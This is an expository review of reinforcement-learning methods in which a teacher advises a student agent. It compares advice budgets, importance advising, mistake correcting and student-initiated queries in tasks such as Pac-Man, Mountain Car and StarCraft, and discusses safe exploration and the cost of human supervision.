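In *UAV Cooperative Control with Stochastic Risk Models* (2011), Geramifard, Redding and colleagues applied a similar check to a team of drones with limited fuel that had to share out tasks. The student started from a conventional planner's safe plan and tried to improve it. According to García and Fernández, someone first marks certain states as forbidden, and the student then uses a model of the task to estimate the chance that its intended action will lead to one of them. If the action looks safe, the student takes it. Otherwise it takes the planner's action, which is assumed to be safe. Geramifard and colleagues reported 8% less risk and up to 30% better performance in simulation.

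García and Fernández point out that this requires someone to mark the forbidden states correctly and the student to have at least a partial model of how the task works. A student with neither can still use a distance trigger, which is probably why that trigger remained attractive even though it acts late.

### Confident mistakes

A student may also be in a familiar state and still not know what to do. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2014; first published in 2009) uses separate tests for this case and for unfamiliarity. Its student has no reward to learn from and learns to imitate its teacher. Each "demonstration" the student requests is a single action for its current state, so it has the form of action advice.

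The student asks the teacher for help when its state is more than three times as far from the nearest earlier example as those examples typically are from each other. It also asks when it is unsure which action the teacher would choose, as happens when the teacher has acted differently in similar states. To set the confidence threshold, the student holds back some of its examples and averages its confidence in the ones it gets wrong. It sets a separate threshold for each boundary between actions, because a single threshold produced too many queries in some regions and too few in others. The distance test is needed as well because, when examples form a ring around an empty region, many classifiers are most confident in the middle.

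In the test, the student drove a car at a fixed 60 miles an hour through slower traffic and could only stay in its lane or change to the next. The simulator paused during each query, which wouldn't be possible in real traffic. All versions began with the same 300 examples from the teacher, and the totals below include them. The last column gives the share of time the trained car spent touching another car.

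| How the examples were chosen | Examples used | Collision rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher chooses | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Student asks, one threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Student asks, several thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher corrects mistakes only | 547 | 0% |
| Student asks and teacher corrects | 703 | 0% |

When the student with several thresholds chose its own examples, it reached a lower collision rate than when the teacher chose them, with fewer than half as many examples. But it stopped asking for help while it was still hitting other cars, because it was confident in some of its wrong actions and neither test flagged them. The collision rate fell to zero only when a teacher watched the student and corrected it.

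Corrections come after the mistake, though. During training, the student that learned from corrections alone had 278 collisions, while the one that could also ask had 188. Asking therefore prevented about a third of the collisions but required some 150 extra examples. This reduction is useful if each collision only dents a bumper, but not much help if the first one destroys the car. The results also come from a single teacher, who was one of the authors, so it's hard to know how well other teachers would do.

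### A student that reports what it expects to earn

Chernova and Veloso's teacher had to watch the student to catch its mistakes. *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* (Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, 2011) removed much of the need to watch. At the start of each episode, the student reports the total reward it expects to earn. The teacher compares this with what its own policy would earn from the same starting state, and demonstrates the task only if the student's figure is lower by more than a set margin.

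The purpose was to save lessons for what the student couldn't reasonably find out alone. A combination lock with 20 switches has about a million settings, so a student might take far too long to find the right one, but a teacher can show it in a single demonstration. The student doesn't need a lesson to learn how often a slippery block falls from a gripper, because it can find out in a few dozen tries.

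When the student knows that it doesn't know something it can learn by trying, it assumes the best possible reward, which leads it to try. For things like the lock, it instead makes a definite guess, often a pessimistic one, such as that the action won't work. Only pessimistic errors can make its report lower than what the teacher would earn.

Suppose the teacher's policy is worth 10 and the teacher accepts a student that is worse by up to 1. In the simplest version of the rule, the teacher steps in when the student reports a value below 9.5. A new student that expects large rewards in places it hasn't visited may earn 3 but report 12, so the teacher does nothing. As the student explores and finds no such rewards there, its report drops to 8, and the teacher demonstrates.

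Walsh and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the number of these lessons grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of pessimistic mistakes the student can make, the precision and certainty required, and the length of time over which rewards matter. A polynomial may be large, but it doesn't double with every switch added to the lock. A similar limit applies to the number of steps between lessons on which the student follows a policy clearly worse than the teacher's.

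The bound holds under several conditions. The student must be able to learn the task's rules with limited numbers of wrong predictions and "I don't know" answers, and it must report the value that its own model gives. The teacher must know the value of its own policy, and each demonstration must begin from the state in which the student starts the episode. In a version without reports, the teacher estimates the student's ability from a batch of episodes, but the student then has to wait longer for help.

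In 28 of 30 runs of a block-stacking task, the student needed one demonstration to learn when each action was possible, and it worked out the success rates itself. A student pessimistic about everything kept receiving demonstrations for several episodes, while one optimistic about everything never received any, because its reports stayed high even as it searched without success. In a second task, the teacher knew how to hunt a monster but ignored the berries nearby. The student learned to hunt from the teacher and discovered the berries itself, so it ended up with a better policy than the teacher's.

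This rule can leave a student without help when it is in danger. A student that has never tried a trap assumes the highest possible reward there, so it reports a high estimate and the teacher stays silent. Walsh and colleagues intended an overconfident student to learn from its own mistakes, which it can do in their setting because each episode starts afresh. But their bound allows many bad steps between lessons, and in a task with a trap, the student may be unable to recover from the first one.

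### What the 2015 survey claimed

García and Fernández's survey makes a strong case for teacher advice as a way to explore safely. Many other methods learn which states are dangerous by visiting them repeatedly, so they offer little protection at the start. A teacher can keep the student away from catastrophic states from its first steps. The survey concludes that a student exploring a task without fixed limits, whatever its exploration method, should also be able to detect risk automatically and be ready to abandon its goal for safety, for example by asking a teacher for help. García and Fernández cite Geramifard's work and their own as evidence that advice works in dangerous situations.

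They also acknowledge that students which ask for help tend to detect danger only in the current state, when it may be too late. They suggest combining such triggers with a learned estimate of long-run risk, which they call an open problem. Hans and colleagues had already made some progress on this, since their safety function is based on the worst reward that follows, not just on the next step.

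Walsh and colleagues' theorem gives the clearest guarantee among these methods, but it limits lessons and poor performance, not accidents. García and Fernández consider PI-SRL completely safe only if the student stops after copying the teacher, and even that failed when the steering became noisier. Rosenstein and Barto pointed to other researchers' work for provable worst-case limits. *Model Estimation Within Planning and Learning*, a 2012 follow-up to the drone work, does aim to guarantee safe behaviour, but the check it builds on is only as reliable as its underlying model.

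Hans and colleagues' scheme would protect the student from damage if the student started in a safe state, the backup policy was safe, and the safety function never overestimated the worst reward ahead. The backup policy could then rescue the student after any action the student took. But the student has to learn the safety function from limited data, and Hans and colleagues left open how large its errors would be.

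## 2012 to 2014: teachers with a fixed budget of advice

The student in PI-SRL could hand control to its teacher in every unfamiliar state, with no limit on how often. This suits a teacher that is an automatic controller, but many teachers can't help so often. In 2012 Lisa Torrey and Matthew Taylor began to study when a teacher should give advice if it can't do so all the time. Their aim was to help students learn faster, rather than to protect them from damage, as in PI-SRL.

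### Advice that fades out

Torrey and Taylor (2012), in *Towards Student/Teacher Learning in Sequential Decision Tasks*, imagined an experienced factory robot instructing a new one from a different manufacturer. The two may store knowledge in incompatible ways, so the teacher can only suggest actions, and it may be far from expert. In an existing method, a student followed an older policy with probability ψ and otherwise chose its own actions, with ψ shrinking during training. This spread advice evenly over all states, including those the teacher barely knew.

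Torrey and Taylor made the probability depend on experience. Each agent counts how often it has changed a Q-value in each state. If the teacher's count is c_T and the student's is c_S, the teacher advises with probability

p(s) = min( 1 − c_S / (c_T + d), ψ )

and stays silent wherever its own count is zero. Suppose ψ is 0.8, the teacher's count is 40 and the delay d is 0. The teacher advises 75% of the time when the student's count is 10 and 25% when it is 30, and stops when it reaches 40. A larger d makes it withdraw later.

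The teachers in the tests had trained for only 20 episodes. In the maze from Clouse's thesis, students learned about as fast with the new rule as with the old one, using roughly a hundredth of the advice. In Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, they learned significantly faster with the new rule. The saving in the maze makes sense because a single wrong turn there does so little harm that most advice is unnecessary. In *Help an Agent Out*, Torrey and Taylor (2012) tested several schedules of this kind, in which advice fades.

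The formula requires the student's count, although the paper assumes that neither agent knows the other's internal workings. The framework Torrey and Taylor published a year later doesn't have this problem, and it replaces the fading probability with a fixed budget of advice.

### The advice budget

In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor assume a teacher that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy π. The teacher sees every state the student enters and every action the student takes, but it can't inspect or change the student's values. It may give advice in n of those states, each time recommending π(s), the action it would take itself.

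Video game developers build training sessions by hand, and Torrey and Taylor hoped that a program that had learned to play a game could teach new players instead. A person can't load a table of Q-values but can follow the suggestion "go left now", so the framework requires the teacher and student to share only a set of actions. The advice budget exists mainly because players have limited patience, but also because communication between machines is limited.

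Too much advice could also hold back a student that differs from its teacher. In an example from Fachantidis and colleagues, a teacher distinguishes two states, but the student perceives less and sees them as one. If the teacher advises left in the first state and right in the second, the student receives contradictory advice for what it sees as the same state. The student would do better to learn whichever action works best on average.

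*Agents Teaching Humans in Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhan, Fachantidis and colleagues, 2014) soon followed up by adapting the methods to people, the intended students, and found that the advice improved their learning in Pac-Man. *When and What to Teach* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the budget for a different purpose, limiting how often a small language model that operates websites may call on a stronger and more expensive one.

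### Four ways to spend it

Torrey and Taylor doubted that anyone could calculate the best way to use an advice budget except in the simplest tasks, so they compared four rules of thumb. In each, the teacher follows these steps whenever the student enters a state and some budget remains.

- *Early advising*: advise. The budget is gone after the first n states.
- *Importance advising*: work out the importance of the state, and advise if it is at least a threshold t.
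- *Mistake correcting*: wait for the student to announce the action it intends to take. Advise if that action differs from the teacher's and the importance is at least t.
- *Predictive advising*: predict the student's action from its past behaviour, then proceed as in mistake correcting.

The importance of a state is the gap between the highest and lowest of the teacher's Q-values there:

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

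Suppose Pac-Man is in a corridor with no ghost nearby, and the teacher values going left at 1,500 points and going right at 1,480. The importance is 20, so it matters little which way the student goes. At a junction with a ghost nearby on the left, the teacher values up at 1,500, down at 1,480 and left at 1,100. The importance is 400. With a threshold of 200, the teacher gives advice at the junction but not in the corridor.

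Clouse's student asked for help when this gap was small in the values it was still learning, whereas Torrey and Taylor's teacher gives help when the gap is large in its own well-trained values. Their rule avoids the main fault of Clouse's, because a small gap between accurate values does mean that the choice hardly matters.

The gap still doesn't account for how likely the student is to go wrong. At the junction, two of the three moves are fine, and a student that has already learned to avoid ghosts needs no help. Fachantidis and colleagues note that the measure is based on the assumption that the student will take the worst action. This assumption wastes advice when the aim is faster learning. It is more appropriate near a trap, where a single wrong choice is enough to get the student caught.

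A year later, Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*, proposed two other measures, the variance of the Q-values and their average distance from the mean, because the gap ignores every value between the highest and the lowest. Neither led to significantly better learning than the gap, and an example suggests why. In one state, say, three actions are worth 100, 98 and 0, and in another they are worth 100, 50 and 0. The gap is 100 in both. A student that chooses at random does worse than the best action by an average of 34 points in the first state and 50 in the second, so it needs help more in the second. But both new measures are higher in the first state, where the variance is 2,179 rather than 1,667 and the average distance from the mean is 44 rather than 33.

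Mistake correcting avoids wasting advice on a student that would have acted correctly anyway. But it requires an extra message at every step, and a person playing a fast game can't announce each move. Torrey and Taylor treated mistake correcting as an upper bound on what a teacher could achieve, and tried to approach that bound without the messages by using predictive advising. After each episode, the teacher trains a classifier on the states and actions it has just observed, which takes about a second.

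The teacher wastes a piece of advice if it predicts a mistake that the student wasn't going to make. If it misses a real one, the student makes the mistake, but in Pac-Man this only delays the lesson because similar situations come up again.

### Starting values

Torrey and Taylor found that the values a student initially assigns to its actions affect how much it gains from advice. Suppose a state has four actions, of which the one the teacher advises is worth 10 and the others are worth nothing, and the learning rate is 0.5.

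An optimistic student starts with every action valued at 20. It takes the advised action, finds it worth less than expected, and lowers its value to 15. The other three actions are still at 20, so on its next visits to that state the student tries each of them before it returns to the advised one. A pessimistic student starts with every action valued at 0. Following the advice raises the advised action's value to 5, so the student repeats it on its next visit.

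Optimistic values are a common way to make a student explore, but they also make it delay using what the teacher has just shown it. Torrey and Taylor therefore used pessimistic values in all their experiments. They give no figures for the difference, so it isn't clear how much their results depend on this choice.

Whether a starting value is optimistic depends on the rewards. Each step in Mountain Car gives a reward of −1, so a starting value of 0 is optimistic there. The student at the cliff edge in the earlier example also started with optimistic values, which is why it abandoned the teacher's correct advice after one try. If its values had started low enough, it would have repeated the safe step except when it explored at random.

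Pessimism is a drawback when the teacher is mediocre. A student that explores 5% of the time and has four actions tries any particular alternative on about one in eighty visits to a state, so it may take a long time to find an action better than the one the teacher advised.

### Results in Pac-Man and Mountain Car

Pac-Man earns 10 points for each food pellet, 50 for each power pellet and at least 200 for each ghost eaten shortly after a power pellet. The episode ends when a ghost catches it or after 2,000 steps. A perfect score is 5,600, and random play earns about 250. Torrey and Taylor's agents learned to score about 2,600 when they perceived the game through 16 simple features, and about 3,800 with 7 carefully designed ones. The budget was 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in one well-played episode, and students trained for 1,000 episodes.

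In Mountain Car, the budget covered advice on 100 steps, again fewer than a good episode takes. Students that divided the car's positions and speeds coarsely learned in about 100 episodes, while those that divided them finely took about 300.

Each learning curve averages at least 30 students. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the most effective one. They compared the areas under the curves for the four methods and for students without a teacher. The table gives the accuracy of the teacher's predictions and lists the methods that did not differ significantly at the 95% level. All other differences in each row were significant. In rows that list only features or grids, the students used Sarsa, the algorithm that learned the safer path away from the cliff, except in the coarse-to-coarse row, where they used Q-learning.

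| Task | Teacher | Student | Actions predicted correctly | No significant difference between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 16 features | 16 features | 79% | Mistake correcting, predictive |
| Pac-Man | 7 features | 7 features | 86% | Early, no advice |
| Pac-Man | Q-learning | Sarsa | 80% | Early, importance |
| Pac-Man | Sarsa | Q-learning | 81% | Mistake correcting, predictive |
| Pac-Man | 7 features | 16 features | 61% | (all differed) |
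| Pac-Man | 16 features | 7 features | 86% | Early, importance, no advice |
| Mountain Car | Fine | Fine | 45% | Early, predictive |
| Mountain Car | Coarse | Coarse | 52% | Early, predictive, no advice |
| Mountain Car | Coarse | Fine | 59% | Early, predictive |
| Mountain Car | Fine | Coarse | 44% | Importance, predictive |

The timing of advice clearly mattered. In Pac-Man, when teacher and student were alike, importance advising was slightly but consistently better than early advising, and mistake correcting was better than both. Students with 16 features gained a lot from any schedule, and did best when their teachers used most of the budget in the first ten episodes. Students with 7 features gained nothing measurable from early advising. They did better when the teacher gave advice more sparingly at first, and the best setting of mistake correcting spread the advice over 100 episodes.

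Predictive advising matched mistake correcting in two pairings where the teacher correctly predicted only 79% and 81% of the student's actions, but did worse than mistake correcting in another where it predicted 86%. Prediction errors matter less for a student that benefits from almost any advice. When a teacher with 7 features predicted the actions of a student with 16, its accuracy dropped to 61%, and predictive advising did slightly worse than importance advising, which needs no predictions.

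In Mountain Car, the predictions were right about half the time, compared with a third of the time for guessing. The classifier had between 1,024 and 2,048 features but only a few hundred examples, all from the last episode. Older episodes would have provided more data, but the student had changed its behaviour since then.

In the most surprising row, a weaker teacher with 16 features advised a student with 7. Mistake correcting and predictive advising both helped significantly, and the students outscored their teacher by the end of training. The teacher did best by spending its budget quickly, before its students overtook it. No teacher in these experiments made a student worse, even when the two used different features to represent the game.

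### StarCraft and a poor teacher

Taylor and colleagues then tried a harder game with a much smaller budget. In their StarCraft task, the student controls a Marine, a soldier with a gun, against a Zergling, a creature that has to get close to attack. The Zergling always wins at close range, so the Marine should shoot it from behind a barrier. The student loses 0.3 points per step, and the last step adds the difference in health between the two fighters. A Marine that never fights gets about −300 over 1,000 steps, and one that kills the Zergling without losing any health gets about 20. Some students learn to walk straight up to the Zergling and die, which ends the episode early with a score of roughly −15.

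Each student received 50 pieces of advice, and each curve was an average over 15 students. A good teacher had trained for 500 episodes and averaged 16.2 points. All its students did significantly better than students without advice, and most of them learned to shoot from cover. Mistake correcting worked best. Importance advising was no better than early advising or *alternate advising*, in which the teacher gives advice once every few steps until the budget runs out.

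A poor teacher had trained for only 200 episodes and averaged −10.7. Its students learned to die quickly. Taylor and colleagues call this a local maximum, better than wandering until time runs out but much worse than winning, and note that it made the correct strategy harder to learn. Pessimistic starting values may have contributed, since they make a student unlikely to try anything else once it has found a tolerable strategy. Alternate advising did much worse with this teacher than with the good one.

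By total reward, the methods otherwise differed in largely the same ways as with the good teacher, so most students of the poor teacher still scored higher than students without advice. The area under the curve measures how quickly a student stops losing points, which a student in this game can do by dying sooner.

### How well the evidence holds up

Comparing the five curves two at a time within each of the ten pairings gives 100 comparisons. If advice had no effect, about five of them would look significant by chance. Torrey and Taylor found more than 85 significant differences, so chance can't explain the overall pattern.

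Picking the best of ten thresholds does favour the methods that use one, though. If all ten were equally good and their measured averages differed only by luck, the best would lie about 1.5 standard errors above the true average. That is more than half the difference needed for significance when comparing two groups of 30. Unless Torrey and Taylor ran the winning threshold again on new students, which they don't report, this inflates the results of every method with a threshold relative to early advising and no advice. It doesn't explain why mistake correcting beat importance advising, since both had the same ten tries.

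Later tests confirm that result and cast some doubt on the value of importance by itself. In 2017 Fachantidis and colleagues trained Pac-Man students for 1,000 episodes with a teacher that had 7 features. These are the average scores per episode:

| Method | Student with 16 features | Student with 7 features |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 1,485 | 3,080 |
| Early advising | 1,910 | 3,113 |
| Importance advising | 2,027 | 3,162 |
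| Mistake correcting | 2,086 | 3,430 |

With early advising, the student with 16 features gained about 70% as much as it did with mistake correcting. For the student with 7 features, importance advising raised the score by less than 3%, not significantly better than no advice, while mistake correcting raised it by 11%. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) had used the same features and settings and found that correcting mistakes in important states was the only method that clearly beat the others. *Agent-advising Approaches in an Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenario* (Cruz, Wueppen and colleagues, 2017) also found mistake correcting best, for a simulated robot that cleaned a table.

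The extra benefit therefore seems to come mainly from knowing what the student is about to do, and that is the information a teacher is least likely to have.

A threshold also has to suit the budget. When Taylor and colleagues set it to 250 for one Pac-Man student, the teacher found too few important states to spend its advice on, and the student learned barely faster than it would have alone. With a very low threshold, the teacher in effect gives early advice. Even a well-chosen threshold can fail because the rule doesn't look ahead. If a teacher has three pieces of advice left and a threshold of 200, and the next three states score 210, 220 and 230, it will have no advice left for a later state that scores 450. Fachantidis and colleagues criticize the method for this and for needing a new threshold for each student, and they propose a teacher that learns when to advise.

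The finding that advice did no harm depends on the teacher knowing the task. In *Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher in rooms without doors, then had it advise a student that needed to find a key and unlock a door. They gave the teacher a single budget modelled on Torrey and Taylor's, equal to 10% of the million training steps. The student often did worse than it would have alone, unless the teacher gave advice only in states very similar to those it had trained on. Deng and colleagues blame the amount of advice the student received early on, when it needed to explore. Advice worked better when it faded steadily to nothing by the middle of training, a schedule closer to Torrey and Taylor's 2012 scheme. The single budget was a hundred times larger than the one in Pac-Man, so the experiment is weak evidence about small budgets.

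The teachers in the 2013 and 2014 experiments were all programs, with exact Q-values for every action and attention that never lapsed. A person would have to estimate each state's importance without those values, and Amir and colleagues left out predictive advising because they didn't want to assume that people would build a model of the student's behaviour. They also objected that the teacher has to watch every state until its budget runs out. In the 2017 tests, a mistake-correcting teacher took an average of 240 episodes to use up its budget on a student with 7 features.

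We can also learn little from the experiments about preventing damage, because the learning curves come from separate test episodes and leave out failures during training. In training, students acted at random 5% of the time, or about 100 moves in a full-length game of Pac-Man, and any of those moves could lead into a ghost. A ghost might catch a student hundreds of times over 1,000 training episodes, but neither paper reports how often this happened. Preventing a death in training improves the teacher's measured results only if the student plays better afterwards.

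These omissions are reasonable in a game that restarts, because each failure ruins at most one episode. They would not be reasonable in a task with traps, because a student that has used up its advice after 100 episodes plays the other 900 alone, and would lose all later reward if it fell into a trap once.

State importance could still help a teacher identify the states next to traps. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.999, avoiding traps is worth 1,000 and falling into one is worth nothing, so the last state before a trap has an importance of 1,000 and passes a high threshold. But the teacher has to know about the trap already, and the budget has to cover every time the student reaches such a state. How often that happens depends on how the student explores, so nobody can fix the number in advance.

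## 2016: who should start the exchange, the teacher, the student or both

Correcting mistakes in important states made the best use of a small advice budget, but the teacher had to watch every step until the budget ran out. In 2016 Amir and colleagues began measuring how much the teacher had to watch, separately from how much advice it gave. They had human teachers in mind, because constant human supervision removes much of the benefit of automation. When the teacher and student are both programs, sending every state to the teacher can also take too much communication.

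They measured the teacher's attention in two ways but didn't set a second budget for it. They counted the states the teacher looks at, and they measured the length of the teaching period, which ends when the teacher looks at a state for the last time. The owner of a self-driving car that is still learning sits in it anyway, so a long teaching period is little trouble, but every look at the road interrupts something else. An expert who comes to a laboratory to train a robot has set time aside to watch it, and mainly wants to finish soon.

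### Rules for asking and rules for answering

Amir and colleagues compared three rules for the student and four for the teacher. In the table, "gap" means the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values. The student and the teacher each calculate it from their own Q-values.

| Rule | Who applies it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ask when important | Student | Gap above 50 |
| Ask when uncertain | Student | Gap below 30 |
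| Ask when unfamiliar | Student | State further than average from the nearest earlier one |
| Early advising | Teacher | None |
| Early correcting | Teacher | Student intends a different action from the teacher's |
| Importance advising | Teacher | Gap above 200 |
| Mistake correcting | Teacher | Gap above 200, and student intends a different action |

Asking when uncertain is Clouse's rule from 1996, and asking when unfamiliar is a version of Chernova and Veloso's distance test.

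In a joint scheme, the student uses one of the asking rules to call for the teacher's attention. The teacher looks at the state only when asked, and uses one of its own rules to decide whether to give advice. After giving advice, it keeps watching until the student no longer needs correcting, then stops until the next query. A teacher that is already paying attention can judge better than the student whether more advice is needed, and watching for a few steps in a row means it switches attention less often.

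In Chernova and Veloso's method, either the student or the teacher can start an exchange alone, but in the joint scheme both have to agree. The teacher therefore doesn't have to watch constantly, but the student gets no help in states where it fails to ask.

### Asking in opposite states

Clouse's student asks for advice where the gap is small, whereas a student following the importance rule asks where it is large. With thresholds of 30 and 50, no state can lead both students to ask.

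Suppose a Pac-Man student has learned a little about ghosts. In an empty corridor, it values going left at 900 points and going right at 885, a gap of 15. At a junction with a ghost nearby, it values going up at 900 and going left, towards the ghost, at 820, a gap of 80. Under Clouse's rule, the student asks only in the corridor, where the gap is small, while under the importance rule it asks only at the junction, where the gap is large.

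The teacher's more accurate values give a gap of 20 in the corridor and 400 at the junction, so the teacher would correct a mistake only at the junction. If the student follows Clouse's rule, the teacher looks at the corridor and sees nothing important, but isn't looking when the student reaches the junction. The student therefore uses some of the teacher's attention without receiving any advice.

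The importance rule works in this example even though the student underestimates the danger by a factor of five. The student's gap only has to pass a threshold that can be set low because the teacher can ignore false alarms.

### Results in Pac-Man

Amir and colleagues used Torrey and Taylor's seven-feature version of Pac-Man. Students played 100 episodes alone before the teaching began. After every 100 episodes of teaching, the experimenters tested each student on 30 games, and they averaged the results over 30 runs.

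They first compared the teacher's rules with the student's rules, without combining them. After 200 episodes with a teacher, students scored an average of 3,056 under mistake correcting and 2,688 under the next best rule. Every rule did better than no advice, but the differences among the rules other than mistake correcting were not significant. When the student alone decided when to call on the teacher, its reason for asking (that a state seemed important, uncertain or unfamiliar) made no measurable difference.

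Mistake correcting required far more attention than the other rules, as the figures below show. The joint scheme in the table combines asking when important with mistake correcting.

| Scheme | States the teacher looked at | Teaching period |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake correcting | 72,382 | 90 or 50 episodes |
| Joint scheme | 64,711 | 140 episodes |
| Ask when unfamiliar | 6,359 | Under 40 episodes |

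Of the student's rules, asking in unfamiliar states required the most attention from the teacher, but still less than a tenth of what mistake correcting required.

The paper gives the teaching period for mistake correcting as 90 episodes in one place and 50 in another. The first figure is probably right, because the paper later describes the joint scheme's period as 50 episodes longer, and the joint scheme ran for 140. The attention counts also support 90. Students in the joint scheme asked on about half their steps, and the teacher looked 64,711 times, which implies roughly 920 steps per episode. A teacher that watched every step of mistake correcting would see 72,382 states in 90 episodes of about 800 steps or in 50 episodes of about 1,450, and 800 is closer to the joint scheme's 920.

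The joint scheme earned an average of 18.5 points more reward than mistake correcting, a difference Amir and colleagues consider too small to matter. It also reduced the number of states the teacher looked at by 11%, which they call substantial, but this is a small reduction given that the student didn't ask for the teacher's attention half the time. The student didn't ask in some of the states where the teacher would have corrected it, so the advice budget lasted longer and the teacher was on call for about 50 more episodes. The car owner might accept this trade, but the expert in the laboratory probably wouldn't.

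The saving was much larger with better students. When students had played 300 episodes alone instead of 100, the joint scheme saved the teacher from looking at about 92,000 states, twelve times as many as with the 100-episode students, and the teaching period was only 10 episodes longer than under mistake correcting. The better students had more accurate Q-values, so they identified important states more reliably. They probably also made fewer serious mistakes, so a teacher that watched every state would have waited longer for a chance to use its advice. But they had less to gain from advice, so the scheme saved the least attention with the students that needed the most help.

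In these comparisons, the students told the teacher which action they intended to take. When they didn't, rewards fell, with or without a joint scheme, but the teacher needed to give the students less attention because it used up its advice budget sooner.

### Why asking when uncertain did worse than asking at random

To check whether the student's choice of states mattered, Amir and colleagues also tested a student that asked for advice at random on half its steps, with a teacher that corrected mistakes in important states. This student earned less reward than one that asked in states it judged important, and it needed more of the teacher's attention over a longer period. So the student's judgment of importance was useful, even though its value estimates were inaccurate.

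With the same teacher, students that asked when they were uncertain or in an unfamiliar state did better than students without advice, but worse than the one that asked at random. Suppose a student passes through 1,000 states, of which 40 are important. If it asks at random half the time, the teacher looks at 500 states and sees about 20 of the important ones. If it asks in the 500 states with the smallest gaps, the teacher looks at just as many states but might see only 5 important ones, which leaves a quarter as many chances to correct a serious mistake.

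Asking for advice in unfamiliar states had a similar problem, because a new state may be harmless and a ghost can catch the student in a familiar one. Amir and colleagues add that recognising unfamiliar states probably requires a similarity measure designed for the task. They had used the plain distance between two states' features.

Students that asked when they were uncertain or in an unfamiliar state did badly in the joint scheme partly because they called the teacher to states that it then judged unimportant. When the teacher did not check for importance, these students had learned about as well as those that asked in important states.

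Unfamiliarity was more useful when the student had a gap in its experience. In another experiment, students played 150 episodes of a version of the game without power pellets, where they couldn't eat ghosts, before moving to the full game. Students with a teacher then improved quickly, while those without advice didn't improve at all. They had already learned to give little weight to the features that describe power pellets, so they never discovered what the pellets were for.

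Asking for help in important states was still the best rule for these students, but asking in unfamiliar states did better than it had before. States near power pellets were both unfamiliar to the student and important, so the student now asked for help in the right places. After 400 episodes, students that asked when uncertain still scored higher than those that asked in unfamiliar states, but they required much more of the teacher's attention.

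### People as teachers

The teacher in these experiments was a trained program that answered at once. Human teachers are less reliable. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely watched a simulated robot learn three tasks and stepped in when they thought it was failing, usually after its progress had stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections.

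Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, tested a form of joint initiation with 20 people. Each person supervised a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area while checking the objects it had detected. The robot could raise an alert, and the person decided whether to guide it. Each person did one session without alerts, one with alerts triggered by fixed rules (such as when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds) and one with alerts triggered by a learned rule. The learned rule took into account whether the robot could make progress alone and whether help was likely to be useful.

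| Alerts | Area explored | Number of alerts | Reported workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 569 m² | – | 51.5 |
| Fixed rules | 596 m² | 17.0 | 43.8 |
| Learned rule | 678 m² | 10.7 | 39.5 |

People reported the lowest workload with the learned rule, and said that alerts reduced the need to keep watching the robot. This suggests that joint initiation makes supervision easier, although the workload scores come from a questionnaire, not a count of how often people looked at the robot. The robot also wasn't learning during the sessions, so the study doesn't show how well people teach under joint initiation.

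Under the learned rule, an average of 11 seconds passed between an alert and the robot exploring effectively again, including the time the person took to respond and the time the robot took to recover. An exploring robot can usually wait that long, but a car at 60 miles an hour travels nearly 300 metres in 11 seconds, so a student driving in traffic would have to ask for help well before it reached the danger.

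### Costly mistakes and beginners

Amir and colleagues didn't expect the importance rule to work everywhere. It suits tasks such as Pac-Man or driving, where a wrong action in certain states does great harm. A robot mapping new territory can immediately reverse each move, and few states are important. They thought that in such tasks it would be more useful for the student to ask when it is uncertain or the state is unfamiliar.

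When mistakes do little harm, the timing of advice may hardly matter. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) had language models advise students learning to walk to an object in a simple grid world. In one of the two tasks, students that used a carefully designed rule for when to ask did better than students without advice. They sent about 80 queries, while a student that always asked would have sent 3,400. The researchers then gave other students the same number of queries without the rule. Asking at random did measurably worse than the rule in only one of four tests, and asking as early as possible did no worse in any.

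For tasks with irreparable mistakes, Plaut and colleagues recommend that the student ask for help in unfamiliar situations. This seems to contradict Amir and colleagues' advice because the two recommendations assume different amounts of knowledge. The importance rule works in a dangerous task if the Q-values it uses already reflect the danger. Amir and colleagues' teacher had finished training, and their students had played at least 100 episodes alone, in which they could learn about ghosts by being caught.

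A complete beginner whose Q-values are all 0 has a gap of 0 in every state, so under the importance rule it never asks, however low the threshold. It could learn that a state is dangerous only by making a mistake there, which is too late if the mistake leads into a trap. If it instead asked in unfamiliar states, it could ask from its first step, since this requires only a record of where it has been.

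When the teacher checks for importance, queries from harmless new states take up its attention but use no advice. Asking when a state is unfamiliar is therefore reasonable for a beginner near a trap, even though it did poorly in Pac-Man. But to avoid the failure at the cliff's edge, the student would have to treat all untried actions as unfamiliar, as well as new states.

People seem to consider both how unsure they are and how serious a mistake would be when deciding whether to ask a question. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people how likely they would be to ask a question before following an instruction. Some instructions were ambiguous, and the possible mistakes ranged from opening the wrong kitchen cabinet to breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. On a scale of 0 to 100, ambiguity raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, and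 the risk of a serious mistake raised it by about 4.

Tsvilodub and colleagues combine the two considerations in a measure called expected regret, the average amount a person stands to lose by acting now instead of finding out first. For a choice between two actions, this is the chance of picking the wrong one multiplied by the resulting loss. In the Pac-Man example, a student in the corridor has a 50% chance of going the wrong way and losing 20 points, so its expected regret is 10 points. At the junction, a 10% chance of losing 400 points gives an expected regret of 40. The student should therefore ask at the junction, even though it is surer of what to do there.

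Expected regret would be a better trigger than either gap rule, but it doesn't solve the beginner's problem. The people in the study could tell from the scenario how bad a mistake would be, while a beginner doesn't know that it could lose 400 points at the junction.

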